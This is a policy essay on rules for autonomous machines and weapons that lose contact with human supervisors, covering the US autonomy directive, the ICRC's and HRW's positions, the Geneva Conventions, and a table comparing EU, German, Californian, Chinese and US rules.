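The exemption for unmanned vehicles matters more. These defenses fire at incoming missiles or drones automatically, while a supervisor watches and can stop the firing. A crewed ship's supervisor is on board and needs no radio link, but an unmanned boat's supervisor is elsewhere, so jamming can cut off supervision just as an attack begins. Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in Breaking Defense, thinks the exemption makes armed ground robots easier to develop, because a system that defends the robot against equipment no longer needs senior review.

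Other autonomous weapons generally need that review. ETO AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They review the weapon's design and intended use, often years before any particular attack, so their approval doesn't ensure that a human can step in when the weapon is out of contact.

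The US Department of Defense requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A commander or operator may exercise that judgment when launching the weapon, by choosing the area, timing and type of target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the US military requires a "human in the loop".

If an autonomous weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. This works somewhat like the warehouse robot's expiring permission, but the directive sets no maximum duration, so the permission might last 15 seconds or several hours, depending on the commander's intentions.

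### Does a human's approval go stale?

In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued for letting machines act on earlier approval. It said that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that this doesn't always require manual control. A commander who has studied an area, confirmed that only enemy vehicles use it and limited the attack to 20 minutes has made a considered decision. Software that carries out that decision might make fewer mistakes than a pilot looking at a broken picture.

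Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall. An artillery shell in flight takes no commands, and some missiles steer themselves toward a target after launch. If every weapon had to abandon its attack when it lost contact, a cheap jammer would be a complete defense. A delivery robot that stops unnecessarily is usually a nuisance, but a drone that unnecessarily abandons its attack on an approaching tank could cost the lives of soldiers who depend on it.

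The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, objects that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. In 2021, it called for limits on how long such weapons operate, how large an area they cover and what they may attack, and for people to be able to supervise them and intervene in time. Human Rights Watch likewise wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

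Their argument becomes stronger as the approval gets older. A truck driving at 10 meters per second could be 100 meters away after ten seconds and six kilometers away after ten minutes. If a drone arrives ten minutes after the approval and searches for "the truck", it may find a different one. Continuous tracking would solve this problem, but the target's surroundings could still change. If civilian vehicles pass the target at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance that at least one passes is about 5% within 15 seconds and about 86% within ten minutes.

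Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attack to be canceled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, although it accepts many similar duties. A commander may learn from another source that civilians have entered the area, yet have no way to tell a drone that is out of contact. The drone would have to detect the civilians itself or stop when its permission runs out.

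The comparison with artillery is convincing only when a drone is out of contact for a short time. A shell lands within a minute or two at a point that someone chose, so little can change on the way. When a drone searches an area for an hour, the situation has much more time to change, and the drone chooses a new target at the end. A drone that guides itself toward a marked truck for fifteen seconds is much more like the shell, and a human has at least seen that truck.

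A workable rule would tie the permitted time to how quickly the situation could change. A drone that attacks only mines in a fenced area could keep its permission for hours, while one looking for trucks on a public road might lose it within seconds. The directive leaves this judgment to commanders, and the ICRC wants binding international law to limit that judgment. In October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General urged governments to conclude such a treaty by 2026.

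### Which rules require human contact?

Of the rules compared here, only the EU machinery regulation prohibits a machine from operating without a working supervisory function. Several others require a human to be available but leave the machine to handle a loss of contact on its own.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires when contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | **Contact required:** autonomous mobile machines may not operate without an active supervisory function, where one is relevant |
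| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | **Open:** people must be able to stop the system, but the article has no separate rule for lost contact |
| German law on driverless cars | In force since 2021 | **Safe behavior required:** the car stops in the safest possible place |
| California's rules | Adopted April 2026; emergency provisions in force since July | **Partly open:** the car must be able to operate without monitoring, and staff must answer first responders quickly |
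| China's GB 44721-2026 | Issued; takes effect July 1, 2027 | **Safe behavior required,** according to an account of the June draft |
| US directive, semi-autonomous weapons | 2023 revision | **Restricted action:** the weapon may attack only targets already selected |
| US directive, autonomous weapons | 2023 revision | **Open:** the weapon may continue within the time and area its commander intended |

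Safe-behavior rules are the easiest to check, because an inspector can cut the link without warning and watch what the machine does. For a driverless car, the inspector could do this at a crossing, on a bridge and beside a blocked shoulder, and record where the car stops each time. To check a contact rule, the inspector would have to confirm that the connection works, and also send an alarm at an unannounced time, perhaps late on a night shift, and measure how long a person takes to stop the machine.
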